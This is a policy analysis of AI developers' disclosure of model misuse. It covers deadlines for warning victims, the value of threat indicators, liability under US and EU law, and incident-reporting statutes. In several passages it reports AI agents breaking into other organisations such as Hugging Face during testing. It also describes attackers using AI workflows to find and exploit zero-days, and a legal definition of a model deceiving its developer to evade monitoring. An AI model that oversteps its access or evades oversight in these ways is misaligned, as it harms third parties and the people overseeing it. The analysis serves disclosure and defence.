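The disclosure deadline for a software vulnerability gives the vendor time to write a patch. In a misuse case, the developer may have no reason to wait, because it can ban the accounts in minutes and often has no patch to write.

Deadlines also work because an outsider enforces them. Project Zero can publish a flaw whether or not the vendor agrees. When a developer finds misuse in its own logs, usually nobody else knows enough to threaten to publish, so the only pressure to disclose comes from the developer itself and, in some places, from legal deadlines.

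The attack may also still be going on. CERT/CC, Project Zero and Anthropic all move faster when attackers are using a flaw, and most break-ins that a developer finds would qualify for that exception. Even seven days is too long for many of these break-ins. In Anthropic's September 2026 report, the ShinyHunters affiliates went from first access to bulk theft at one software company within hours.

Moving quickly also carries risks. An operator who notices a ban or sees a victim changing passwords may destroy evidence or switch to accounts that the developer hasn't found. Police may want a few more days to identify someone. In the 2025 espionage case, GTG-1002, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them over ten days, so the operators probably knew something was wrong well before Anthropic had mapped the operation. The bans were reasonable, because leaving the accounts open would have let the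 operators keep using Claude to attack about thirty organisations.

### How long developers take

Developers rarely publish enough dates for readers to measure their delays. The table uses the dates they have given. The last two rows are break-ins by the developers' own models during testing. Nobody misused a model in those cases, but they show how quickly a developer can act.

| Case | Starting point | Victims told | Public account | Delay to publication |
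|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Detected in mid-September 2025 | During the next ten days | 13 November 2025 | About 59 days |
| Oldest activity in Anthropic's September 2026 report | Disrupted in December 2025 | No date | September 2026 | At least eight months |
| Fake dating apps | Active in April 2026 | No date | September 2026 | At least four months |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | OpenAI made the connection on 20 July 2026 | 21 July | 21 July | One day |
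| Break-ins by Anthropic's models | Identified on 24 July 2026 | From 27 July | 30 July | Six days |

The developers were much faster when their own models were to blame. They had no criminals to tip off in those cases, and Hugging Face had already made its break-in public, so OpenAI couldn't have kept the matter quiet for long. Still, Anthropic sent out notices only three days after finding the break-ins, so it is hard to argue that a first warning must take weeks.

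Anthropic can also tell a government about misuse that is still happening. In June 2026 it wrote to US senators about Alibaba's copying of Claude, which Anthropic later said continued until July. An upcoming Senate hearing gave Anthropic a reason to hurry that it doesn't have when the victim is a small company.

These are delays to publication, and some victims presumably heard much earlier. Anthropic could show this by adding four dates to each case: when it detected the activity, first warned a victim, first told another company and banned the main accounts. The dates would rarely help an attacker, who already knows when the bans happened.

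Saving cases for a large report lets readers compare them and gives the developer time to check its conclusions, but the oldest case isn't published until the newest is ready. A developer can publish indicators as soon as they are ready and put the longer analysis in the collected report.

### How long an indicator is useful

Suppose an attacker keeps using a server for *L* days after the developer first sees it, and a defender learns the server's address after *d* days. Blocking the address then protects the defender for

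*max(0, L − d)* days.

A warning about an attacker's server gives no protection if it arrives after the attacker has stopped using the server. If the attacker will use it for another 14 days, a warning that takes two days to arrive gives 12 days of protection, and one that takes 60 days gives none.

A private alert is faster, but a public report reaches more people. Developers can compare the two by multiplying the days of protection each provides by the number of organisations that act on it. In an invented example, 30 organisations act on a private alert and 500 act on a public report.

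| Indicator | *L* | Private alert on day 2 | Public report on day 10 | Public report on day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented server | 14 days | 360 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Phishing domain | 30 days | 840 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Method of getting in | 400 days | 11,940 | 195,000 | 170,000 |

The method loses only about an eighth of its value between day 10 and day 60, so a developer that publishes after two months can still write a useful report about methods. By then, however, its list of server and domain addresses will mostly be out of date. If the developer sends only the private alert, the 30 organisations get the fastest warning, but nobody else ever learns the method.

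The model treats *L* as fixed, although publishing can shorten it. As described earlier, North Korean hackers sometimes looked up new entries about themselves within an hour. If the attackers drop the server on day 10 because they have read the report, the report's 2,000 becomes zero, and the private recipients lose four days of protection each. Finding another server takes the attackers some effort, but not much. This is a reason to send addresses privately first and publish a few days later, by which time the organisations most at risk have blocked them.

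The model also counts only future attacks. The same formula works for finding past break-ins if *L* is the number of days the victim keeps its logs. If a company deletes its logs after 90 days and indicators arrive 59 days after an attack, it would have about a month to search the logs from that attack. If the indicators arrived after eight months, those logs would be gone. Small organisations often keep logs for only a short time, so they depend most on a quick warning.

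Because GTG-20006 rebuilt its malware so readily, *L* for one of its file hashes could be a day or less. No public report will come out fast enough to help defenders block those files. Developers could measure *L* for other indicators by recording the dates they first and last saw each one, and they should publish both dates.

### Four clocks

Victims, other developers, authorities and the public can do different things with a warning, so each could have its own deadline. The deadlines below are a proposal, and their lengths are judgement calls.

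| Recipient | The clock starts when the developer | Deadline | Good reason to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | Has good evidence that an intruder got in or holds a working credential | 24 hours | A specific police request, for a few days at most |
| Other developers | Bans an account, or sees the group using another company's model | 2 days | The lead would identify a victim |
| Authorities | Has evidence of a serious crime, or can't reach a victim | 2 days, or at once if a life is in danger | The authority may be behind the misuse |
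| The public | Has banned the main accounts | 10 days for indicators, 45 for a full account | Victims are still removing the intruders, or a flaw has no patch |

The developer's first message to a victim can be short and can include unconfirmed findings. Claude sometimes reported stolen passwords that didn't work, so the developer may not know whether a credential is real. The developer can tell the victim this and let them check, which often takes minutes.

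A 24-hour deadline could have limited the use of a stolen API key, which ShinyHunters affiliates used for about three weeks. If Anthropic had noticed the theft on the first day, the owner could have cancelled the key on the second. The deadline wouldn't have stopped the affiliate who took over a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

The Russian-speaking group GTG-50020 attacked about 30 AI companies in about four days. If it attacked them at an even pace and Anthropic noticed at the end of the first day, a warning one day later would have reached about 15 companies before the group did. A warning after the full two days allowed for warning other developers would have reached only seven or eight in time. An attack in progress therefore calls for the 24-hour deadline even when the companies at risk are developers and the intruders haven't reached them yet.

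A warning also needs someone to receive it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for ways to report security flaws to 264 AI companies and found none at 96 of them (36%). If the thirty targets were typical, about eleven had no such channel. The study covered reports of flaws, but a company with no channel for those is unlikely to have one for tips about misuse. The clearing house that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose could keep a list of contacts. They cite FLARE-AI, a tool that university researchers released in July 2026 to send reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, as an early step.

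The 45-day public deadline looks achievable. Anthropic finished mapping the GTG-1002 operation around 25 September 2025 and published on 13 November, about four days later than the deadline would have allowed. It never published indicators, so it would have missed the ten-day deadline for those. Disclosure of the oldest activity in the September 2026 report would have missed both deadlines by months.

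These timelines can conflict. While GTG-20006 was attacking guests through hotel Wi-Fi, an intelligence agency might have wanted the group left undisturbed to learn whom it was targeting. But each day of delay would have exposed more guests, and the group's targets included Ukrainian officials. It seems reasonable to let such an agency delay a public report by weeks, but a warning to victims by only a few days. The developer should get the request in writing with an end date, and later disclose that somebody asked it to wait.

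The vendors that Project Zero consulted worried that staff would rush to fix flaws with a deadline while more serious ones without a deadline waited. Similarly, an investigator with 24 hours to warn a company about a stolen key may put off a slower, more dangerous case. A developer could also avoid a deadline by being slow to decide that its evidence is "good". Counting the public deadline from the ban makes this harder because the ban leaves a record, but a developer could then delay the ban. Fixed deadlines will work best if the developer publishes how often it misses them and why.

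### When attackers find the flaws

GTG-10007, the group in Changsha, is the hardest case for any set of disclosure deadlines. Anthropic describes AI workflows that examined the software inside network appliances, wrote code to exploit suspected flaws and tested it on the group's own copies of the products. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group also confirmed several zero-days in a major security product and tried to exploit the same kinds of appliance at government organisations in several countries.

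Anthropic therefore had evidence of a crime and possibly of unpatched flaws in other companies' products. It banned the accounts and added monitoring. Anthropic doesn't say in its account of the case whether it told the vendors, though they could be among the "industry partners" with whom it says it shared intelligence in general. Banning the accounts doesn't fix any flaws, and the group keeps the exploits it has already built.

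The usual reason for giving a vendor 30 or 90 days is that attackers may not know about the flaw yet, but here they knew first. Anthropic's own seven-day limit for flaws under attack is the closest fit, at least for any flaw the group tried to use on a real target. It isn't clear that Anthropic would apply that limit, because it wrote the policy for flaws it reports itself, and the new deadlines don't cover AI findings that no person has reviewed. The same question is more pressing for the French-speaking hacktivist's WordPress flaw, which had already been used to break into websites.

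Some of the dozen findings were probably wrong. Vendors already receive many bad reports, and PHP's security team worked through more than 100 invalid, duplicate or unreproducible ones between July and mid-October. Anthropic could reduce the burden by testing the findings before passing them on, but that would take time and require access to the products. It would be better to send each vendor the relevant part of the logs within a day or two, marked as unconfirmed and starting with the flaws the group had successfully tested. The vendor has the source code and can check the findings much faster than Anthropic.

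The organisations that own the appliances shouldn't have to wait for the vendor. Anthropic could privately tell the targeted governments which product to watch and advise them to restrict access to its management page until a patch arrives. If seven days pass without a patch, Anthropic could give everyone that advice without describing the flaw. Naming the product publicly is risky because it would tell other attackers which product to target with their own AI agents, but staying silent would leave every other customer unaware of a flaw that at least one group may already be exploiting.

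A developer can publish its public report on a separate schedule as long as the report doesn't identify the products. Anthropic's September report named neither the appliances nor the security product, so it probably gave other attackers little they could use. Anthropic could still have said whether the vendors knew about the flaws and how many they had fixed. Customers can't tell from the report whether the group's exploits still work.

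## Legal protection for developers who share

Before a developer sends part of its logs to a vendor, its lawyers will want to know who could sue. If the developer banned a user by mistake and passed their details to other companies, the user could claim a breach of privacy or contract. A firm could sue for defamation if a public report names it, as Anthropic named LKM Company. The victim of a break-in could argue that the developer warned it too late or should never have let the attacker use the model. If several developers exchange lists of banned customers and all refuse to serve them, those customers could allege an illegal boycott under antitrust law. Regulators can also open a case based on a developer's admission that its safeguards failed.

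Some of these claims, such as the privacy suit, concern the act of disclosing, while others concern what the disclosure reveals about the developer, such as weak safeguards. US law protects developers well against the first kind when the case involves hacking, but it protects them very little against claims about their own failures.

### What the 2015 Act protects

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act) because companies were reluctant to tell the government and one another about attacks. *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024), from the Departments of Homeland Security (DHS) and Justice (DOJ), explains how to use the Act but has no legal force of its own. Sharing is voluntary. To get the Act's protection, a company must share a "cyber threat indicator" or a "defensive measure" for a cybersecurity purpose,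 meaning to protect an information system or the data in it.

A cyber threat indicator is broader than an indicator of compromise such as an IP address. It is any information "necessary to describe or identify" one of the following:

- malicious reconnaissance, such as probing a network for weaknesses
- a security vulnerability, or a way of exploiting one or defeating a security control
- a way of tricking a legitimate user into letting an attacker in
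- the command and control of malware
- the harm an incident caused or could cause, including what the attacker took
- any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, if no other law prohibits disclosing it

A defensive measure, such as a firewall rule, detects or blocks a threat. The word "necessary" limits how much a company can share. DHS and DOJ warn that the full contents of a hacked computer's hard drive, or network logs in bulk, may fall outside the Act, while indicators taken from them qualify. A developer that shares a month of an attacker's conversations runs the same risk.

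The company must also remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. In a phishing case, it can keep the sender's address but should usually remove the recipients' names. But if, for example, an attacker has taken over one employee's account at a large corporation, other companies need that exact address, because blocking everyone at the corporation would cause too many false alarms. DHS and DOJ ask for particular care with the content of users' communications, which is most of what an AI developer holds.

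A company that meets these conditions gets several protections. The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) requires courts to "promptly" dismiss any lawsuit over the sharing. Companies that exchange indicators are exempt from federal antitrust law for doing so, but not for conduct such as price-fixing. Nobody can obtain the indicators from the government through a public-records request, and sharing them doesn't waive trade secret protection. Government agencies can't use the indicators to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through enforcement, but can use them when writing cybersecurity rules.

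The protection depends on whom the developer tells.

| Recipient | Must a court dismiss suits over the sharing? | Do the limits on public records and regulatory use apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Another company, or an ISAC | Yes | Once the information reaches a government body |
| DHS, through its official channels | Yes | Yes |
| The developer's own federal regulator | Yes | Yes |
| The FBI, as the first contact | No | Yes |
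| A foreign government | No | No |
| Everyone, in a public report | Unclear | No |

The FBI row looks worse than it is, because DHS and DOJ say that reporting a crime to the police generally doesn't create liability. A developer that goes to DHS first is also protected when it discusses the same indicator with the FBI. The foreign government row is a bigger problem. The Act covers sharing with federal and "non-Federal" entities, and it defines the latter to exclude foreign powers. If Anthropic directly warned the North African and Ukrainian governments targeted by the Russian group GTG-20006, the Act probably didn't protect the warning.

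The Act also requires recipients to respect lawful restrictions that the sender puts on the information. A Traffic Light Protocol label might count as one. An ISAC that mishandles the information loses its own protection without affecting the developer's.

### Which kinds of misuse fit

Congress wrote the Act for attacks on computers. It defines a cybersecurity threat as an action, not protected by the First Amendment, that may lead to an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of an information system or its data. The definition excludes actions that only violate a consumer service's terms. The Congressional Research Service notes in *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) that the Act doesn't specifically address AI. No court appears to have applied the Act to a misuse disclosure, so the judgements in this table are based on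 the Act's definitions.

| What the developer wants to share | Does the Act cover it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and malware from an espionage case | Yes | Ordinary indicators |
| A stolen API key, with its owner | Yes | The thief has unauthorised access |
| A prompt that tells an agent how to exploit a flaw | The relevant part | It describes a method of attack, but the rest of the conversation may not |
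| A jailbreak that produces weapons advice | Doubtful | The safeguard protects people outside the system |
| A banned account's email address | Depends on the reason for the ban | Hacking fits, but breaking the terms of service alone does not |
| Distillation through fake accounts | Partly, perhaps | Extracting hidden reasoning may breach confidentiality, but ordinary answers go to any customer |
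| A romance scam | Usually no | The victim sends money without anyone attacking a computer |
| An influence operation | Usually no | Posts don't harm a system, and some of the speech may be protected |
| A biological weapons case | No | The danger is to people, not computers |

The Act can cover some of what a criminal does and not the rest. Stealing a victim's bank password is an attack on an information system, but persuading the victim to make the transfer is not. Anthropic could share the addresses of an Iranian user's fake anti-censorship pages under the Act because the pages served malware. It probably couldn't have shared them if they had carried only propaganda.

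The biology row matters most. A developer that thinks a laboratory is making a virus more dangerous has a stronger reason to share what it knows than one that has found a phishing site, but the Act gives it no immunity, antitrust exemption or limit on what regulators do with the information. The developer would have to rely on other laws and on contracts. The Frontier Model Forum has built its own legal arrangements to protect its members' intellectual property and keep them within antitrust law. It also helps that the DOJ and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, although their statement, like the Act, is about cyber threats.

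Distillation is the gap in the Act's coverage that companies and policy researchers most want Congress to close. *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes that the Act explicitly protect the sharing of unusual query patterns, API abuse and coordinated extraction. CNAS says companies don't know which AI issues the Act covers, and that the government's latest guidance, from November 2025, doesn't mention AI. Michael Daniel, who co-wrote the article, runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies share intelligence. He told Roll Call for *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI needs, but that they would "absolutely" benefit from an update on distillation.

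An update limited to distillation would mainly protect the developers' own business. Scam victims and people at risk from a biological weapon have no industry group asking for a definition that would help them. A broader update could protect good-faith sharing about any serious crime, but users would lose some of the protection the present narrow definition gives them, because companies could share much more information about them without facing a lawsuit.

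### User conversations and the Stored Communications Act

The Stored Communications Act of 1986, which Congress wrote with email and rented computer storage in mind, restricts companies that carry or store messages for the public. Unless an exception applies, they can't knowingly give the contents of a user's messages to anyone. "Contents" includes the meaning of a message, so a company can't avoid the rule by paraphrasing it. Companies also can't volunteer account records, such as a name or billing address, to the government, though they can give them to private companies. If a company breaks these rules, the affected user can sue, and the law sets minimum damages of $1,000.

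Courts don't appear to have settled whether this law covers chatbot conversations, so a cautious developer will assume that it does. An email provider carries a message to somebody else, but a person who writes to ChatGPT is writing to OpenAI's own system. That makes OpenAI look more like the recipient, who can usually show a message to others. The law also covers companies that store and process data for users, as chatbot services do, but only if the company has no right to look at the contents for other purposes. Many developers reserve the right to use consumer chats for training or safety research, while promising business customers more privacy. The law may therefore protect business customers' API requests better than consumers' chats.

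Four exceptions matter for misuse disclosure:

- **Consent.** A developer can disclose contents if the user agrees, and might argue that users agreed by accepting its privacy policy. This is more convincing if the policy says plainly when the developer will contact the police or other companies.
- **The developer's own rights or property.** This suits distillation and stolen access. It is a poor fit for a scam that harms only the victim.
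- **Contents found by accident.** A provider can give police messages that it came across inadvertently and that seem to concern a crime. A developer that searches its logs for criminals can't easily call the result an accident.
- **Emergencies.** A provider can give the government contents and records if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay.

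The emergency exception permits disclosure but doesn't require it. OpenAI's old threshold for contacting the police, which required "imminent" planning, was close to the exception's wording. The looser criteria it described after the Tumbler Ridge shooting fit the exception less well, because it's hard to argue that a case requires disclosure "without delay" if the messages don't suggest when the attack might happen. The law also defines the government as US federal, state and local bodies, so OpenAI might need users' consent, or have to go through the FBI, to send a conversation to the Canadian police. British Columbia is suing OpenAI for failing to send one, so the company faces legal risk whether or not it discloses.

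In hacking cases, the 2015 Act largely solves this problem. It lets companies share cyber threat indicators "notwithstanding any other provision of law", and DHS and DOJ conclude that it overrides conflicting federal and state laws, including privacy laws. A developer can therefore give a victim the commands an intruder ran, even if they came from a protected conversation. This makes the Act more valuable to an AI developer than to a typical security company, which gets its indicators more often from network traffic and malware than from private conversations. If the Act lapses, the developer will have to rely on the four exceptions again.

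Users can reasonably object to this arrangement, because someone whom a developer wrongly identifies as a hacker may lose access to several companies' models and be unable to sue over the sharing. The government can also use an indicator for some purposes beyond cybersecurity, such as prosecuting fraud or espionage. The Congressional Research Service reports that recent inspector general reviews found no personal information shared in violation of the Act. Those reviews examined a system that mostly carries technical data, so they provide little evidence about the sharing of chatbot conversations. Developers could reduce the harm from wrong identifications by recording whom they told about a user and sending all of them a correction if the user's appeal succeeds.

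### European data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any personal data, whatever the type of misuse. An email address is personal data, and an IP address often is. A company needs a legal basis to share such data, usually a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the harm to the person concerned. The regulation's preamble lists network security, fraud prevention and reporting possible crimes to the authorities as legitimate interests, so sharing data about a scam is easier to justify under the GDPR than under the 2015 Act.

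But the developer gets no immunity. It must share only what is necessary, and for the most serious violations regulators can fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. There are also limits on sending data outside Europe and on private companies processing data about criminal offences. A list of "confirmed scammers" that circulates among developers in several countries could violate both limits. A list of scam domains with no names attached would be much safer, and many recipients would find it just as useful.

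### A law that keeps expiring

The 2015 Act was set to expire after ten years, and Congress has let it lapse twice. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) dates the lapses from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026. The second extension ran to the end of September. A stopgap funding bill then extended the Act to 11 December, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*. As of early December, the Act is in force but due to expire within days.

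Companies can still share information during a lapse, and the Act still protects anything they shared before it, as the law firm Mayer Brown (October 2025) explained. The Act does not protect anything shared during the lapse. In *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026), the law firm DWT advised companies to find out whether they had another legal basis for sharing.

A lapse can fall in the middle of an investigation, as the first one did. It began days after Anthropic finished mapping GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage operation. Anthropic sent its early warnings in September 2025, while the Act was in force, but any indicators it shared in October did not have the Act's protection. It published its report on 13 November, the day after Congress restored the Act. Anthropic gave no legal reason for the date, and the timing may well be a coincidence.

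The main obstacle to a long renewal is Senator Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee. He wants to add an amendment that would "prevent the government from trying to restrict speech" by sending the FBI to social media companies. He objects that CISA, the cybersecurity agency, contacted those companies during the Biden administration about posts on COVID-19 and the 2020 election. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, told Roll Call that Paul "continues to be the impediment".

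Paul's amendment could affect misuse disclosure, though it has little to do with sharing malware indicators. A developer may tell a government about accounts it thinks are part of a foreign influence operation, and officials may then urge a platform to remove them. If the developer is wrong, the accounts may belong to ordinary citizens. A carefully written amendment could stop officials from threatening platforms while still letting them pass on a developer's evidence, but careless wording could discourage them from passing on anything.

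Most others involved want a long renewal. Thirty-five business groups wrote to the leaders of the armed services committees on 1 November, asking them to extend the Act by ten years, to 2035, in the annual defence bill (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026). The House version of the bill includes the extension, but the Senate version doesn't. Trump administration cyber officials have also asked for a simple extension. Peters has one bill that would do this and another that would also apply the protections retroactively to the first lapse. A separate House bill from September 2025 would make "relatively minor amendments" for AI, according to WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025). Daniel prefers a medium-term renewal that gives Congress time to rewrite the definitions. That seems better,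 because a ten-year extension would remove most of the pressure on Congress to deal with AI.

### Do lawsuits keep developers quiet?

The Frontier Model Forum argues that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties or lawsuits. Two GAO reports offer some support for this. *Cybersecurity* (2025) found that the 2015 Act had contributed positively to sharing. According to Bureaucracy Times, experts in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) said uncertainty about liability was a key reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools.

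There is much less evidence about the size of the effect. CNAS quotes a congressional staffer who estimated that letting the Act expire would cut the flow of threat information by "maybe" 80 to 90 percent. But seven months later Daniel, who had co-written that article, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term extension. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. Those could include AI developers, most of which have only a few years' experience of sharing threat information. CNAS also notes that in 2000 a financial industry group knew about the ILOVEYOU virus hours before the government did and didn't directly alert the agencies, but it doesn't show that fear of lawsuits was the reason.

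A recent lawsuit and a federal inquiry could lead lawyers at other developers to conclude that it is safer not to look for break-ins by their own models. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, which the state called a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. The FTC confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in a consumer protection inquiry. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and Axios later reported that it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Both companies had disclosed their own models' break-ins within days, and Anthropic had found its cases only by looking for them.

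That would be worse than silence about known cases, because nobody can warn the victim of an undiscovered break-in. But the lawsuit doesn't show that disclosure hurt OpenAI, because California is suing over the company's safeguards. Investigators might have traced the intrusion to OpenAI anyway, and a court would probably have treated concealment more harshly. The 2015 Act wouldn't block a suit over safeguards even if OpenAI had first sent its findings to DHS. The Act's liability shield covers suits over sharing information, and its limit on regulatory use protects only lawful activity. A regulator can also demand the original records from the developer.

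A law that did block it would be hard to defend. A developer could run a careless test, break into another company and then escape responsibility by publishing a report. Hugging Face would bear the losses from a risk that OpenAI had taken. The developers who most needed the protection would also tend to have the worst safeguards.

### Three designs

Congress could protect disclosures about a developer's own failures in three main ways. Full immunity would block any claim based on what the developer disclosed. A bar on using the disclosure as evidence would let victims and regulators sue, but they would have to prove their case without it. Conditional protection would reduce penalties only for developers that disclosed in time.

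An invented example shows how each would affect a developer's decision. A developer finds that its weak safeguards contributed to a break-in. If it tells the victim, it has a 50% chance of losing a case that costs it $10 million, with $4 million going to the victim as compensation and $6 million to a regulator as a fine. If it says nothing, it has a 10% chance of being found out and paying the same $10 million plus $15 million for hiding the problem. The evidence bar reduces the chance of losing after disclosure to 30%. Conditional protection removes the fine but not the compensation.

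| Rule | Expected cost of telling | Expected cost of silence |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | $5 million | $2.5 million |
| Full immunity | $0 | $2.5 million |
| Bar on evidence | $3 million | $2.5 million |
| Conditional protection, told in time | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| Conditional protection, told late | $5 million | $2.5 million |

Without protection, a developer has less to lose by staying silent. Full immunity gives it the strongest incentive to share, but leaves the victim with nothing and treats a developer that waits six months the same as one that shares the next day. The evidence bar isn't quite enough in this example, because its effect depends on how easily the other side can prove the same facts from the developer's logs, which a court can order the developer to produce. If that is easy, the bar gives the developer little protection, and if it is hard, the victim may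 lose a good case.

Conditional protection makes disclosing a break-in cheaper than hiding it, and still lets the victim recover its losses. Aviation has a similar arrangement. US pilots who report an unintentional violation to a NASA-run system within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless they committed a crime or the violation caused an accident. As the last row shows, a developer that has missed the deadline would do better to stay silent, so the protection should shrink gradually with delay instead of ending at the deadline. Congress could also raise the penalty for hiding a break-in. In this example, a concealment penalty above $40 million would make disclosure cheaper even without protection, but only if the authorities really discovered one hidden case in ten.

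The law should probably treat a developer's disclosure separately from the failure it reveals. Congress could extend the 2015 Act's legal protection to good-faith warnings about scams, biological threats and other serious misuse. Developers would have to remove irrelevant personal information, as the Act already requires, and correct mistakes, which would be a new duty. For a developer's own failures, Congress could reduce fines in return for prompt disclosure without reducing compensation. Developers that knowingly ignored a serious weakness should get no reduction. They would still have some reason to hide such cases, and only a legal duty to report, with a real chance of getting caught, would change that.

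## What the law already requires developers to report

California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law requiring AI developers to report certain incidents to an authority. The two American laws are aimed mainly at disasters and don't cover most of the misuse that developers describe in their public reports. The EU's law covers more, though it is unclear how much more.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*, but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. In the EU, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice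 gives developers one way to comply. Most large Western developers signed its safety chapter in 2025, but Meta refused.

The American columns below follow the legal texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, has summarised the code's reporting rules.

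| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026? | Yes | No, starts 1 January 2027 | Yes |
| Models covered | Those that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train | The same, if developed, deployed or operating in New York | Those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| What to report | "Critical safety incidents" | The same | "Serious incidents" |
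| To whom | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Contents | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, whether it involved internal use | The same | Timeline, harm, people affected, chain of events, the model's role, corrective action, root cause |
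| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests | Exempt from public-records requests | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both American laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours and require the developer to tell the police or another suitable authority. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue can be fined for failing to report.

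### What counts as an incident

California and New York define a critical safety incident in the same four ways:

- Someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
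- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

When a person misuses a model through an ordinary account, usually only the second definition, which involves a catastrophic risk, could fit. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

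The EU's definition is much wider. It covers a single death, serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Harm counts whether the AI led to it directly or indirectly. The code gives developers two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other harm.

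Whether the American laws cover a model also depends on how much computing power was used to train it. A developer that builds an equally capable model with less computing power than the threshold doesn't have to report anything the model does. California encourages reports about smaller models but doesn't require them. Its Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definition of a covered model. Developers rarely publish how much computing power they used, so outsiders often can't tell whether the law covers the model involved in a particular case.

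### Three kinds of misuse

Courts and regulators don't appear to have applied any of these laws to a misuse case, so the answers here are based on the laws' definitions. The answers assume that the model is large enough to be covered and that New York's law is in force.

| Case | Reportable in California and New York? | Reportable in the EU? | What would make it reportable in the two states |
|---|---|---|---|
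| Intruders use a model to break into a company and copy its customer records | No | Probably, if the breach is serious | The model attacks without human supervision and causes more than $1 billion in damage |
| A gang uses a model to defraud thousands of people | No | Doubtful | The model runs the fraud without supervision and takes more than $1 billion in a single incident |
| A laboratory asks for help making a virus more dangerous, and the model refuses | No | No | The model gives expert-level help, and more than 50 people die or are seriously injured |

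In several of the most serious break-ins in Anthropic's September report, a person directed every step, so they wouldn't count as cyberattacks "with no meaningful human oversight" however much damage they did. The $1 billion threshold is also a poor fit for data theft, because a company still has its data after someone copies it, and the laws explicitly exclude a fall in the value of its shares from counting toward the threshold.

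In Europe, the five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches fits this case better, provided the developer can tell from its logs that the intruders succeeded. Separately, the GDPR usually requires the company that lost the data to notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of learning about the breach. But a company that hasn't noticed the break-in won't know to report it. The developer may know about the break-in, but none of the three laws requires it to warn the company.

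The operators of the fake dating apps would have had to take an average of $40,000 each from some 25,000 people to reach $1 billion in losses, and a court would have to treat those losses as one incident. They also used paid workers, so the model did not carry out the fraud by itself. Under the EU's definition, the loss of one victim's life savings might count as serious harm to property, but it is less clear whether thousands of small losses would.

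A blocked request hasn't harmed anyone, so it isn't a critical safety incident. Even the 24-hour rule in the American laws wouldn't apply, because it covers only critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk. Read literally, SB 53 doesn't require a developer to call anyone when it sees a user preparing to release a virus, until the virus has hurt people. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic told government authorities anyway.

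California's law also didn't cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The Institute for Law & AI was more cautious, finding that three of the four definitions didn't apply and that the fourth, on deceptive models, might not either. It also objected to setting "an exceptionally high bar" for a report that places very little burden on a developer.

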